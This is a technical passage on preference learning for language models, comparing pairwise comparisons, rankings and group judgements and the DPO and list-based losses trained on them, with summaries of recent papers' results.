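| Worth in independent random pairs | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive count of the pairs in a ranking | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Ranking, full likelihood | 2.33 | 3.83 | 12.3 |
| Ranking, split into pairs | 2.25 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-K choice | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Separate pairs for the same reading | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses 6% of its information when it has four items and about 12% when it has nine. The loss stays below 25% however long the ranking is. Asking annotators only for the best of four loses 61%. The annotation task therefore matters much more than the method used to fit the answers.

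Suppose 100 people judge the same four equally good responses and an analyst estimates the score gap between two of them. The standard error is 0.35 if each person judges one random pair, 0.28 if each picks the best of the four, and 0.18 if each ranks all four, with either fitting method. An analyst who split the rankings into 600 pairs and treated them as independent would report 0.14, which understates the error.

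By the table's calculation, a prompt with a ranking of nine should get three times the weight of one with a ranking of four (10.8 against 3.6). Summing the pair losses gives it six times the weight, and averaging them, as InstructGPT does, gives both prompts the same weight. Averaging looks more reasonable if annotators' mistakes tend to affect a whole ranking at once, because a longer ranking then adds less than the formula assumes.

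### When the responses differ in quality

One comparison of two responses provides information $p(1-p)$ about the gap between their scores, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. When the gap is large, nearly everyone picks the better response, so the answers hardly depend on whether the gap is 4 or 5.

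This hurts some formats more than others. Suppose A is far better than B, C and D, which are equally good. Everybody picks A as the best of four, so the analyst learns nothing about the other three. Half of all random pairs contain A, and those pairs also give no information about the other three. An annotator who ranks all four still has to order B, C and D. For the gaps among those three, the ranking is now worth 4.7 random pairs with the full likelihood and 4.5 after splitting, while the best-of-four choice is worth nothing. If A were far worse than the others instead, the best-of-four choice would be worth 2.7 random pairs, because it would effectively be a best-of-three choice.

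The amount of information lost by splitting a ranking into pairs also depends on the scores, though only slightly in the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Splitting keeps 99% of the information about the gap between A and B, 96% for A and C, and 93% for B and C. The loss is largest for B and C, the two lowest-scoring responses, where the full likelihood gains information from a choice made after the strongest competitor, A, has been removed.

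Zhu and colleagues give formulas for the variance of both fits for any set of scores. The printed information matrix for the full likelihood counts each pair twice, so it should be halved. The error is visible at K = 2, where the two methods are the same fit but the printed formulas make the full likelihood look twice as precise.

### Do the guarantees improve with longer rankings?

Such calculations describe what happens with a lot of data. Theorists also want guarantees for a limited number of rankings, and the results for that case seem contradictory at first.

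Zhu and colleagues studied a simplified reward model. Each response has $d$ numerical features, which in practice would come from a language model without its last layer. These features stay fixed, and training only decides how much each one counts. For $n$ rankings of K responses, and leaving out terms that don't involve K, they proved these limits on the typical error in the estimated gaps:

$$\text{full likelihood: } K^2\sqrt{d/n} \qquad\qquad \text{splitting: } \sqrt{d/n}$$

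The first limit is five times as high for rankings of nine as for rankings of four. However, a higher upper limit does not imply a larger error, and Zhu and colleagues consider this limit likely to be loose in its dependence on K. According to the Fisher calculation, moving from four to nine equally good responses should instead reduce the error by a factor of 1.8.

Their other results agree with that calculation. They showed that with enough data the full likelihood has the smaller variance, as statistical theory predicts for a maximum-likelihood fit. In simulations with three random features per response and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had a smaller error than splitting the rankings into pairs when K = 4, and the difference was larger when K = 9.

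Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a limit that does fall as rankings get longer, which they believe is the first of its kind. In their setting a prompt arrives in each round, an algorithm picks up to K responses from a larger pool, and an annotator who follows Plackett-Luce ranks them. After T rounds the algorithm must name the best response to each prompt. The error is how far its picks fall short of the true best, on average. If every set has K responses and T is large, the error is at most about

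$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. They describe the two limits as matching when every set is full, but the limits differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so the true rate could lie anywhere between them. For nearly equal responses the upper limit seems closer to the truth. The worth of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, and error falls with the square root of information.

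The theorem counts rounds, so a ranking of nine responses counts the same as a pair. If a developer's cost comes from reading responses, the relevant number is KT, the total number of responses read, and the theorem's limit depends only on that number. A thousand rankings of four therefore get the same guarantee as two thousand pairs. At equal reading cost, the argument for rankings depends on the constant factor that the theorem leaves out, which is 1.9 for K = 4 in the calculation above.

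### Why splitting can win in experiments

Lee and colleagues proved that splitting has the same leading term as the full likelihood, and splitting did better in their experiments. This seems to contradict the proof that the full likelihood is more efficient.

Zhu and colleagues compared two exact fits to the same rankings, while Lee and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that also chooses which responses to show. The algorithm looks for the set with the highest average uncertainty, starting from the most uncertain pair and adding responses as long as the average doesn't fall. With the full likelihood, calculating that uncertainty requires averaging over every order in which the annotator might rank the set. This takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues approximated it with five random orders. With splitting, they could calculate the uncertainty exactly from the pairs.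 At K = 5, splitting raises the error by only about 4% for equally good responses, and a crude approximation elsewhere in the algorithm can easily raise it by more.

The approximation also takes time. For 200 rounds with sets of ten, the full version took 6.9 seconds and the split version took 1.3 seconds.

Their main simulation used five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses per prompt. Errors fell as K rose from 2 to 10, both with the full likelihood and with splitting. After 200 rounds with K = 5, the shortfall averaged over 20 runs was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with splitting. That difference isn't large. One rival method in the same test collected only pairwise comparisons, for which the two losses are identical, and its two results still differed by 0.01.

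The proofs can't explain the results of those 200 rounds. Both guarantees contain a second term that matters less as T grows, and for the full likelihood that term is multiplied by $K^4$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term dominates for about 20 million rounds with splitting and about 8 trillion with the full likelihood, assuming five features, K = 5 and the smallest size the theorem allows for the true parameters. This comparison favours splitting, but it only compares the bounds that the theorists could prove.

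Lee and colleagues also tested real text, using 5,000 prompts each from TREC Deep Learning, which has 100 candidate answers per prompt, and Nectar, which has seven. Each answer's features were 2,048 numbers from the language model Gemma-2B. Over 20,000 rounds, errors again fell as K rose from 2 to 7. They ran only the split version in this test, so we can't tell from it which fit is better. When the algorithm could show all seven Nectar answers, it showed 4.8 on average, because adding the rest would have lowered the average uncertainty.

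All the rankings in these experiments were simulated. For the real text, they came from "true" scores supplied by an existing reward model. A simulated annotator is as careful with the seventh response as with the first, but people may not be.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in the robotics paper *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, compared ranking with choosing, also in simulation. The simulated user had hidden priorities for driving on a highway or landing a spacecraft, such as keeping to the lane or touching down close to the pad. An algorithm estimated these priorities from the user's answers to 25 questions. Each question showed three or five possible movements, and the user either picked the best or ranked them all. Over eight runs per condition, the algorithm estimated the priorities better from rankings than from choices, whether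 the user saw three movements or five. Ranking three movements worked as well as choosing the best of five.

For equally good options, the formulas above make a ranking of three worth 2.3 pairs and a best-of-five choice worth 1.6, so ranking three should have done better. The two may have tied because the algorithm picked options that would narrow down the priorities as much as possible, and five options gave it more ways to do so than three. The team recruited 15 people to train a physical robot arm, but used pairwise choices there and did not test the ranking method with people.

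### Margin and connectivity

The discussion so far has assumed random pairs drawn from the same K responses. A real dataset covers thousands of prompts, and its value also depends on which responses are compared. Zhu and colleagues built an example with four options in which an agent that always takes the highest-scored option falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. An option that annotators rarely compare can get a badly inflated score, and the agent tends to pick such options. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score fixes this. The same failure can occur with rankings, since a pair is a ranking of two responses.

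Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identified two quantities that govern how well a reward model orders new responses. The margin is the true gap in score between two responses. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons tie the scores together. To define it, take any two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that training could produce, and write $\Delta f$ for the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair:

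$$\lambda = \text{smallest value of } \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the test responses to each prompt}}$$

If $\lambda$ is near zero, two scoring functions can agree on every comparison in the dataset and still disagree about the responses that matter.

Suppose each of the four responses about the sky has its own free score, and all four matter equally. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the analyst can raise the scores of A and B together without changing the gap within either pair. The data therefore don't determine whether B is better than C, and connectivity is 0. A chain of comparisons, A with B, B with C and C with D, gives a connectivity of 0.78. Comparing one response with each of the other three gives 1.33. Splitting a ranking yields all six pairs, which give 2.67.

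A reward model scores responses by features they share with responses to other prompts, rather than fitting a separate score to each one. These shared features can link A and B to C and D, and datasets of isolated pairs depend on such links. A ranking directly links the responses to a prompt, so the developer relies less on the model's ability to generalise.

Pukdee and colleagues then bounded the reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that it puts in the right order. The order is certain to be right when the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. For any threshold $k$,

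$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(|\text{margin}| \ge k) \;-\; \frac{c}{k^2\lambda}$$

where $c$ grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with more data. Wide margins leave room for error, and high connectivity keeps errors small. (Wide margins are good here because the goal is only to get the order right. Someone estimating the exact size of a gap learns least from lopsided pairs.)

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spread the true scores out evenly while keeping their order. This markedly improved accuracy when data were scarce, but the benefit shrank as data grew. They also varied how the rejected responses were chosen. Choosing mostly very bad or mostly very good ones lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Raising connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

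They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every model on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Of the four, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and SHP comes from Reddit.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
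| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the evidence is weak, because UltraFeedback would be expected to do best on its own kind of data, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity.

The same paper covers choices that don't follow Bradley-Terry, for instance because people's tastes differ. Fitting then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed choice frequencies, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held and 6.6 when it didn't, and more data can't remove all of the extra error. Splitting rankings into pairs gives the scores that best match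 how often each response beats each of the others. Maximizing the full likelihood gives the scores that best match whole rankings. The two sets of scores can differ when Plackett-Luce is wrong, however many rankings the analyst collects.

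## Training on several responses to one prompt

A developer who has judgements of several responses to one prompt has to decide which responses to train on. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, so many developers keep two responses and throw the rest away. Other methods train on the whole list of responses.

People also use the phrase "best of n" for a way of building training pairs, in addition to a person's best-of-K choice and best-of-n sampling. A developer draws n responses during training and scores them, usually with a reward model. The best response becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair, and one of the others becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs changes the language model, whereas best-of-n sampling leaves it unchanged and requires generating n answers for every question a user asks.

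### What each construction keeps

Suppose a reward model gives each of five answers to the question about the sky a score out of ten. A gets 9, B gets 8, C gets 5 and D gets 4. A fifth answer, E, only repeats the question and gets 1.

| Construction | What the model trains on | Score gaps | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over E | 8 | B, C, D |
| Best against a random other | A over one of B, C, D, E | 1, 4, 5 or 8 | The other three |
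| All pairs | Ten pairs | 1 to 8, average 4 | Nothing |
| Full list | A, B, C, D, E in order | All of them, in one example | Nothing |

Pairing the best response with the worst is the usual choice when a reward model supplies the scores. Pairing the best with a random other response became common through UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The chatbot Zephyr's developers paired the top response with a random one of the other three.

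DPO uses only the order within a pair, but the gap between the two responses still determines what the model can learn. Preferring A to E can teach the model to answer the question instead of repeating it, while preferring A to B can teach it to explain technical terms, which is more useful to a model that already writes decent answers. Training on all pairs also includes D over E, which favours a false answer over an empty one and teaches the model how to rank the worst responses.

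DPO also scales each update by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 50% at the start of training and falls to 2% once the model's internal score for the preferred response is 4 points higher than for the other, so easy pairs soon contribute little.

### Why more samples can make worse pairs

Drawing more responses moves both ends of the range outwards. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averages are:

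| Responses drawn | Best, above the mean | Gap from best to worst | Gap from best to the worst of only five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2σ | 2.3σ | 2.3σ |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 3.7σ | 3.0σ |
| 200 | 2.7σ | 5.5σ | 3.9σ |

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing more responses to each prompt brought no steady improvement, although a better chosen response ought to help. The researchers used four models built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They drew between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. As the number of responses grew, results for the base Llama model fluctuated, while those for the instruction-tuned Llama model fell.

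To find out which pairs work best, they picked seven responses from each set of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they trained 84 versions across four models. The best rejected response was the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest-scoring one. When it was paired with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, about 3 points more than when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest. Pairs with scores too close together did much worse. The model won 34.6% when the rejected response was itself one standard deviation above the mean.

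Pairing the best response with the worst also produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, which led them to suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may have a glaring flaw that makes it easy to reject and that the model rarely produces anyway.

Their practical rule is to choose the best of all n responses and reject the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it is only 1.2 standard deviations below on average. The rule comes closer to their best pairing in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which is 3.9σ at 200 responses, compared with 4σ for the best pairing. With this rule, results mostly improved as n grew from 5 to 200, with a slight drop for one model at the end.

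The rule improves less on ordinary practice than on pairing the best response with the worst at the same n. With 400 responses per prompt, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best against worst. But the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO, had already reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five responses, which is about one point lower with one-eightieth as many responses.

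### Losses for a whole list

Write $s_i$ for DPO's score of response $i$, without the term that cancels: $s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$. Number the responses from best to worst. Putting these scores into the Plackett-Luce formula for a ranking gives the list form of DPO:

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The first term favors A over the other four responses, the second favors B over C, D and E, and so on. The Starling models that Lambert mentions used the same formula one step earlier, to train a separate reward model. GPT-4 provided the rankings for this, ordering seven responses to each prompt.

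One-against-many keeps only the first term, and so needs to know only which response is best:

$$L_{\text{one}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, allowed several winners. Their method, MPO, divides the responses into an accepted and a rejected set and minimises

$$L_{\text{set}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{accepted}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{all}} e^{s_j}}$$

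Under the usual choice model, the fraction is the probability that a single pick from the whole pool falls in the accepted set. The accepted set consists of the responses with high individual scores, so nobody has to judge the sets as wholes.

These losses differ in which responses they push up and down. The pushes are easy to calculate at the start of training, because the model equals its reference copy and every $s$ is 0. The table scales these pushes so that the upward ones add up to 100.

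| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | +100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| DPO, best against a random other (average) | +100 | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| One-against-many | +100 | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| DPO, all pairs | +67 | +33 | 0 | −33 | −67 |
| Plackett-Luce, full list | +51 | +35 | +14 | −18 | −82 |
| MPO, A and B against the rest | +50 | +50 | −33 | −33 | −33 |

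B is a good answer, but two of the constructions push it down as hard as they push down E, because they record only that B lost to A. The full list puts 82% of its downward push on E, the only response that loses in every term.

The way each loss divides its push among the responses changes during training. One-against-many pushes hardest on whichever loser the model currently scores highest. If B's score rises 2 points above those of C, D and E, B takes 71% of the downward push. MPO pushes hardest on the winner that already scores highest. If A's score gets 2 points ahead of B's, A takes 88% of the upward push, so a high score for A can make the loss small even if B's score stays low.

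A weighted version, W-MPO, takes the size of the reward scores into account again. For each response, it adds α times the score's distance from the average to $s$, which gives outliers more influence. In the example, the average is 5.4, so with α at 0.5, E would initially receive 74% of the downward push instead of 33%.

### How much lists gain over pairs

Gupta and colleagues first trained on UltraFeedback's own responses and ran the DPO baseline themselves. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.6% with DPO and 18.4% with MPO for Mistral-7B, and 16.9% and 18.4% for Llama-3-8B. W-MPO reached about 20% with both models. One-against-many did worse than DPO on Mistral, at 15.2%, and slightly better on Llama, at 17.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts, DPO and both forms of MPO scored within half a point of each other.

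The gain in a second experiment is far larger, from 40.3% to 49.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but nearly all of it could come from better reward-model scores instead of the new loss. The 40.3% figure for DPO was copied from the SimPO paper, where a different reward model had scored the responses. With a stronger reward model, the same DPO recipe reached the 48.2% mentioned above.

They also compared the methods on less data. On Mistral, MPO trained on 25% of the prompts had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on 50%. MPO uses four responses per prompt and DPO uses two, so both runs trained on the same number of responses. The amount of judging differed, though, because finding the best and worst responses in a set requires scoring all of them.

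Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, made a cleaner comparison. They drew five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them once, and trained with different losses on the same scores. Besides Plackett-Luce they tried a Mallows model, in which the chance of picking a response as best shrinks by a fixed factor for each place it stands lower in the true order. With a factor of one half and four responses, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, however large or small the differences in quality. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

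| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% |

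Plackett-Luce training on the best of five beat DPO by 8 points before the correction for length and by 0.1 points after it. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from what the correction removes, chiefly the judge's bias toward longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which had no such correction, the gain was 3 points. Replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss on the same best-and-worst pairs raised the uncorrected score as much as moving from pairs to lists did, so the form of the loss mattered at least as much as the number of responses.

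All-pairs training did worst among the trained versions in the table. The proof that splitting a ranking into all its pairs recovers the right scores applies to fitting scores with plenty of data, whereas DPO changes a language model in a limited number of steps. Each prompt here supplied seven overlapping pairs, some between responses of nearly equal quality, and this repetition may have caused overfitting, as it did in InstructGPT's reward model.

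Longer rankings did not raise the win rate further. With the Mallows loss, the uncorrected win rate was 53.0% when training used the top two responses in order, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four (equivalent to ranking all five). Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to get right and adds noise. Training on five responses took 3.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for pairs.

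Two papers from 2026 also compare pairs and lists on the same judgements. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, each written by a different model. They then measured how well the order of a trained model's probabilities for the responses matched the reward model's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With the same number of training steps, the smallest model scored 0.113 with the Plackett-Luce form of DPO and 0.100 with pairwise DPO. Two other models scored 0.047 against 0.042 and 0.453 against 0.448. These gains are small, and the second is within the noise.

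The experiment also favoured lists, because Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. A different loss for the same rankings did much better, reaching 0.165 on the smallest model. It weights each response by its rank and gives more weight to comparisons between distant ranks. In a test of written answers, a judge preferred Llama 8B trained with the Plackett-Luce loss to its untrained version only 48.6% of the time, so training with that loss did not help there. The judge preferred the model trained with the best of the new losses 55.3% of the time.

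In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their models wrote eight solutions to each problem. DPO used one of the best and one of the worst, while the list methods used all eight.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
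| Plackett-Luce list | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

The ordinary list loss helped little on the harder tasks, and ties are a likely reason. If three of the eight solutions are right and five are wrong, 15 of the 28 pairs have a winner. A strict ranking puts the other 13 pairs in an arbitrary order, so the model is trained on differences that nobody observed. GraphDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, applies one-against-many to each response in turn but compares it only with strictly worse ones. On GSM8K, this beat the strict list by 3.6 points, twice the strict list's gain over DPO.

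Human rankings also contain ties. InstructGPT's developers could drop the tied pairs, but a loss over a whole list must handle ties explicitly. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a method for this, Mult-DPO, which lets several responses share a rank and approximates the total Plackett-Luce probability of all orderings consistent with the ties.

### Choosing which bad responses to train on

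A model can write dozens of responses to a prompt, many of them near-copies, and training on all of them is expensive. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, keep the best response and choose k rejected ones to set against it with a one-against-many loss. They propose three ways of choosing:

1. **Bottom-k** takes the k lowest-scoring responses.
2. **Clustering** sorts the responses into k groups by meaning, using numerical representations of the texts, and takes the lowest-scoring response from each group.
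3. **Opt-Select** picks the set $S$ of k responses that minimises

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i} \, \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ the average reward and $d_{ij}$ the distance in meaning between two responses.

If the model had written E four times in slightly different words, bottom-k with k = 2 would reject two of those versions. Clustering would probably reject one version of E and the false answer D, which is more useful because D is a different kind of mistake. Opt-Select is based on the assumption that lowering the probability of one response also lowers the probability of similar ones, so the rejected responses should be similar to as many bad responses as possible.

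The last two methods can both reject a good answer. If a cluster contains only good responses, clustering still rejects the one with the lowest reward. In Opt-Select, rewards run from 0 to 1, so the worst response counts at most 2.7 times as much as the best. Opt-Select can therefore still pick from a group of good answers that is far from all the others. Even so, AMPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

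### Scores from models in place of human rankings

None of these comparisons used human rankings for training. Reward models or GPT-4 scored the responses in the chat experiments, and programs checked the mathematics and code. Language models also judged the finished chatbots. Human judgements entered only indirectly, through the data used to train some of the reward models.

This limits what can be concluded about human data from the results. The Skywork reward models, which supplied the scores for Tang and Feng, for Haldar and colleagues and for the larger of the two MPO gains, were trained on pairwise preferences, so even their rankings of five responses derive from pairwise data. The experiments test how best to train a language model on a reward model's ranking. They can't show that a person's ranking contains information that the same person's pairwise choices would miss.

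If people order the middle of a list less reliably than a reward model does, list losses could gain less from human rankings than they did here. They could also gain more, since a person's ranking may reflect qualities that the reward model never learned to score. Finding out would require training on the same human rankings both as full lists and as pairs.

The annotation task also restricts which of these methods a developer can use. A best-of-K choice doesn't identify the worst response, so the developer can use one-against-many or pair the best response with a random other, but can't pair it with the worst. A best-worst choice supplies the pair that most developers train on, and a full ranking supports every loss described here except W-MPO, which needs numerical scores. The rule of rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean needs scores and a large sample, and few projects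 could pay people to read 200 answers to one question.

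## Comparing groups of responses

A ranking of any length orders individual responses. In a group comparison, an annotator reads two sets of responses to the same prompt and judges which set is better as a whole. This judgement can depend on a property that no single response has.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of an image generator with the prompt "a software engineer". An annotator who sees one picture of a man and one of a woman has no reason to prefer either, but ten pictures that all show men may be worse than a mixed ten. The same applies to text. Someone who asks for a random digit has no reason to prefer 3 to 5, but a model that nearly always answers 7 isn't picking at random. Ten story openings could each be good but lack variety as a group, for example if they all begin with a lighthouse keeper finding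 a letter.

The argument for collecting group comparisons has two premises:

1. Some qualities belong to the distribution of a model's outputs and not to any one output. Examples are variety, balance and calibration, which means producing each outcome as often as it should occur.
2. Judgements of single responses can't express these qualities.

If both are true, neither pairs nor rankings of single responses retain them, however many an annotator provides.

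### What happens when every response is equally good

Suppose a model asked for a random digit answers 7 in 40% of cases and each other digit in 6.7%. Annotators comparing two digits would split evenly, and annotators ranking all ten would tie them, so a reward model would give every digit the same score. Training with the usual KL penalty only scales the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives. With equal scores, the model would therefore still answer 7 in 40% of cases.

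Scoring single digits by $r(y) = -\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ would fix this, because it cancels the original probabilities. It scores 3 higher than 7 by $\beta \ln 6$. Nobody could work out that difference just by looking at a 3 and a 7, because it depends on how often the model produces each. The second premise therefore holds for annotators who see only the responses, but not for a program that can count the model's outputs.

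### Variety without group judgements

One way around the first premise is to ask for a list. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that requesting several candidates in one pass gave more variety than drawing them separately, at comparable quality. A list of ten openings is a single response, so an ordinary pairwise comparison can judge its variety. This helps a user who wants ten openings, but not ten users who each ask for one opening and all get one about a lighthouse keeper.

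Training also removes variety that pairwise data contain. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is 0.41. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would choose A over B 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this to the penalty term and splits it into two parts with separate weights, so that the model's outputs can match the 60–40 split. Pairwise data can therefore preserve balance when the desired shares are shares of votes, but votes between two pictures don't determine what share of the engineers should be women.

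Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, reward variety with a separate rule. Their method, DivPO, changes only how a developer picks pairs for DPO:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer sets aside a pool of high scorers and a pool of low scorers.
3. The rarest response in the high pool becomes the chosen one, and the most common response in the low pool becomes the rejected one. "Rare" can mean improbable under the model, full of uncommon words, or unusual according to another language model.

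When asked for a random character, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Variety was measured on 10,000 generated characters by dividing the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. The average across the three attributes was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO on fresh responses and 54% after DivPO on fresh responses. In a second task, listing five keywords for a story, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. Neither task involved people judging groups of responses.

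A rule can restore variety without group labels, but someone has to decide how much variety is right. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Rewarding variety would push the probability of heads towards 50%. They instead trained the model by comparing how often each outcome appeared in 64 draws with how often it should appear, which brought heads down to 4%. This method requires known target frequencies, which a request for a story doesn't provide.

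A rule can also measure the wrong kind of difference. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) had three people rate sets of five stories from three systems. A standard automatic measure, the distance between numerical representations of the texts, had put the DDPO system slightly ahead of the paper's own system. The raters gave DDPO 2.95 out of 5 for diversity and the paper's system 3.87. They may have noticed sameness that the measure did not detect. But they also gave DDPO only 1.8 for quality, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect that bad writing lowered its diversity score.

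### A loss for groups

Wang and colleagues put the group label into the loss. They apply Bradley-Terry to a winning group $W$ and a losing group $L$, each with $k$ responses. The probability of drawing a particular group is the product of its members' probabilities. Taking the geometric mean, so that group size doesn't matter, makes the group's score an average of its members' DPO scores, the $s_i$ of the list losses above:

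$$L_{\text{group}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W} s_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in L} s_j\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $k = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. They call this method mDPO. They also made a group version of IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two scores.

The formula has no term for variety, so five copies of one opening score the same as five different openings with the same individual scores. Variety affects training only through how often each response appears in the winning and losing groups. If the winning groups contain evenly spread digits and the losing groups come from the model above, 7 makes up 10% of the winning responses and 40% of the losing ones, so training lowers its probability.

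Ordinary DPO can use the same signal. If a developer draws one digit at random from each group, 3 beats 7 six times as often as 7 beats 3. With β at 1, an exact fit to those pairs cancels the model's sixfold bias towards 7. So pairs can carry information about balance, as long as someone has labelled the groups first. The DPO baselines in the experiments below used pairs from the same labelled groups, so the experiments compare two ways of using a group label, not group labels with judgements of single responses.

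A group label also doesn't show which responses made the group better or worse. Arabi and colleagues had this problem with a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which leaves zero if every response gets the group's score. Scoring four subgroups of 64 separately avoided the zeros but did not reduce the typical error on their main training targets. Giving each response credit according to whether its outcome was too rare or too common removed 79% of the error.

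### Experiments with group labels

Wang and colleagues' simplest test used random integers. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups, in which the winning group was evenly spread over an interval and the losing group wasn't. On 100 new prompts, mDPO produced a more even distribution than DPO 80% of the time, and the group version of IPO beat ordinary IPO 95% of the time. DPO beat a baseline without preference training 99% of the time, which makes sense if randomly drawn pairs provide much of the training signal.

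The image experiment used 50 occupations and kept 10 for testing. Each winning group had six pictures, one for every combination of two genders and three races. The losing groups were the default output of the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The measure of balance was the chance that two randomly picked images differ in gender or race. For gender, this rose from 0.11 before training to 0.35 with mDPO, equivalent to going from a 94–6 split to a 77–23 split.

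The fiction comparisons used more than 8,000 prompts. The winning groups were stories by Llama 3 8B, which was told to write in five different genres. The losing groups were stories by the older Llama 2 7B, which was not told to do this.

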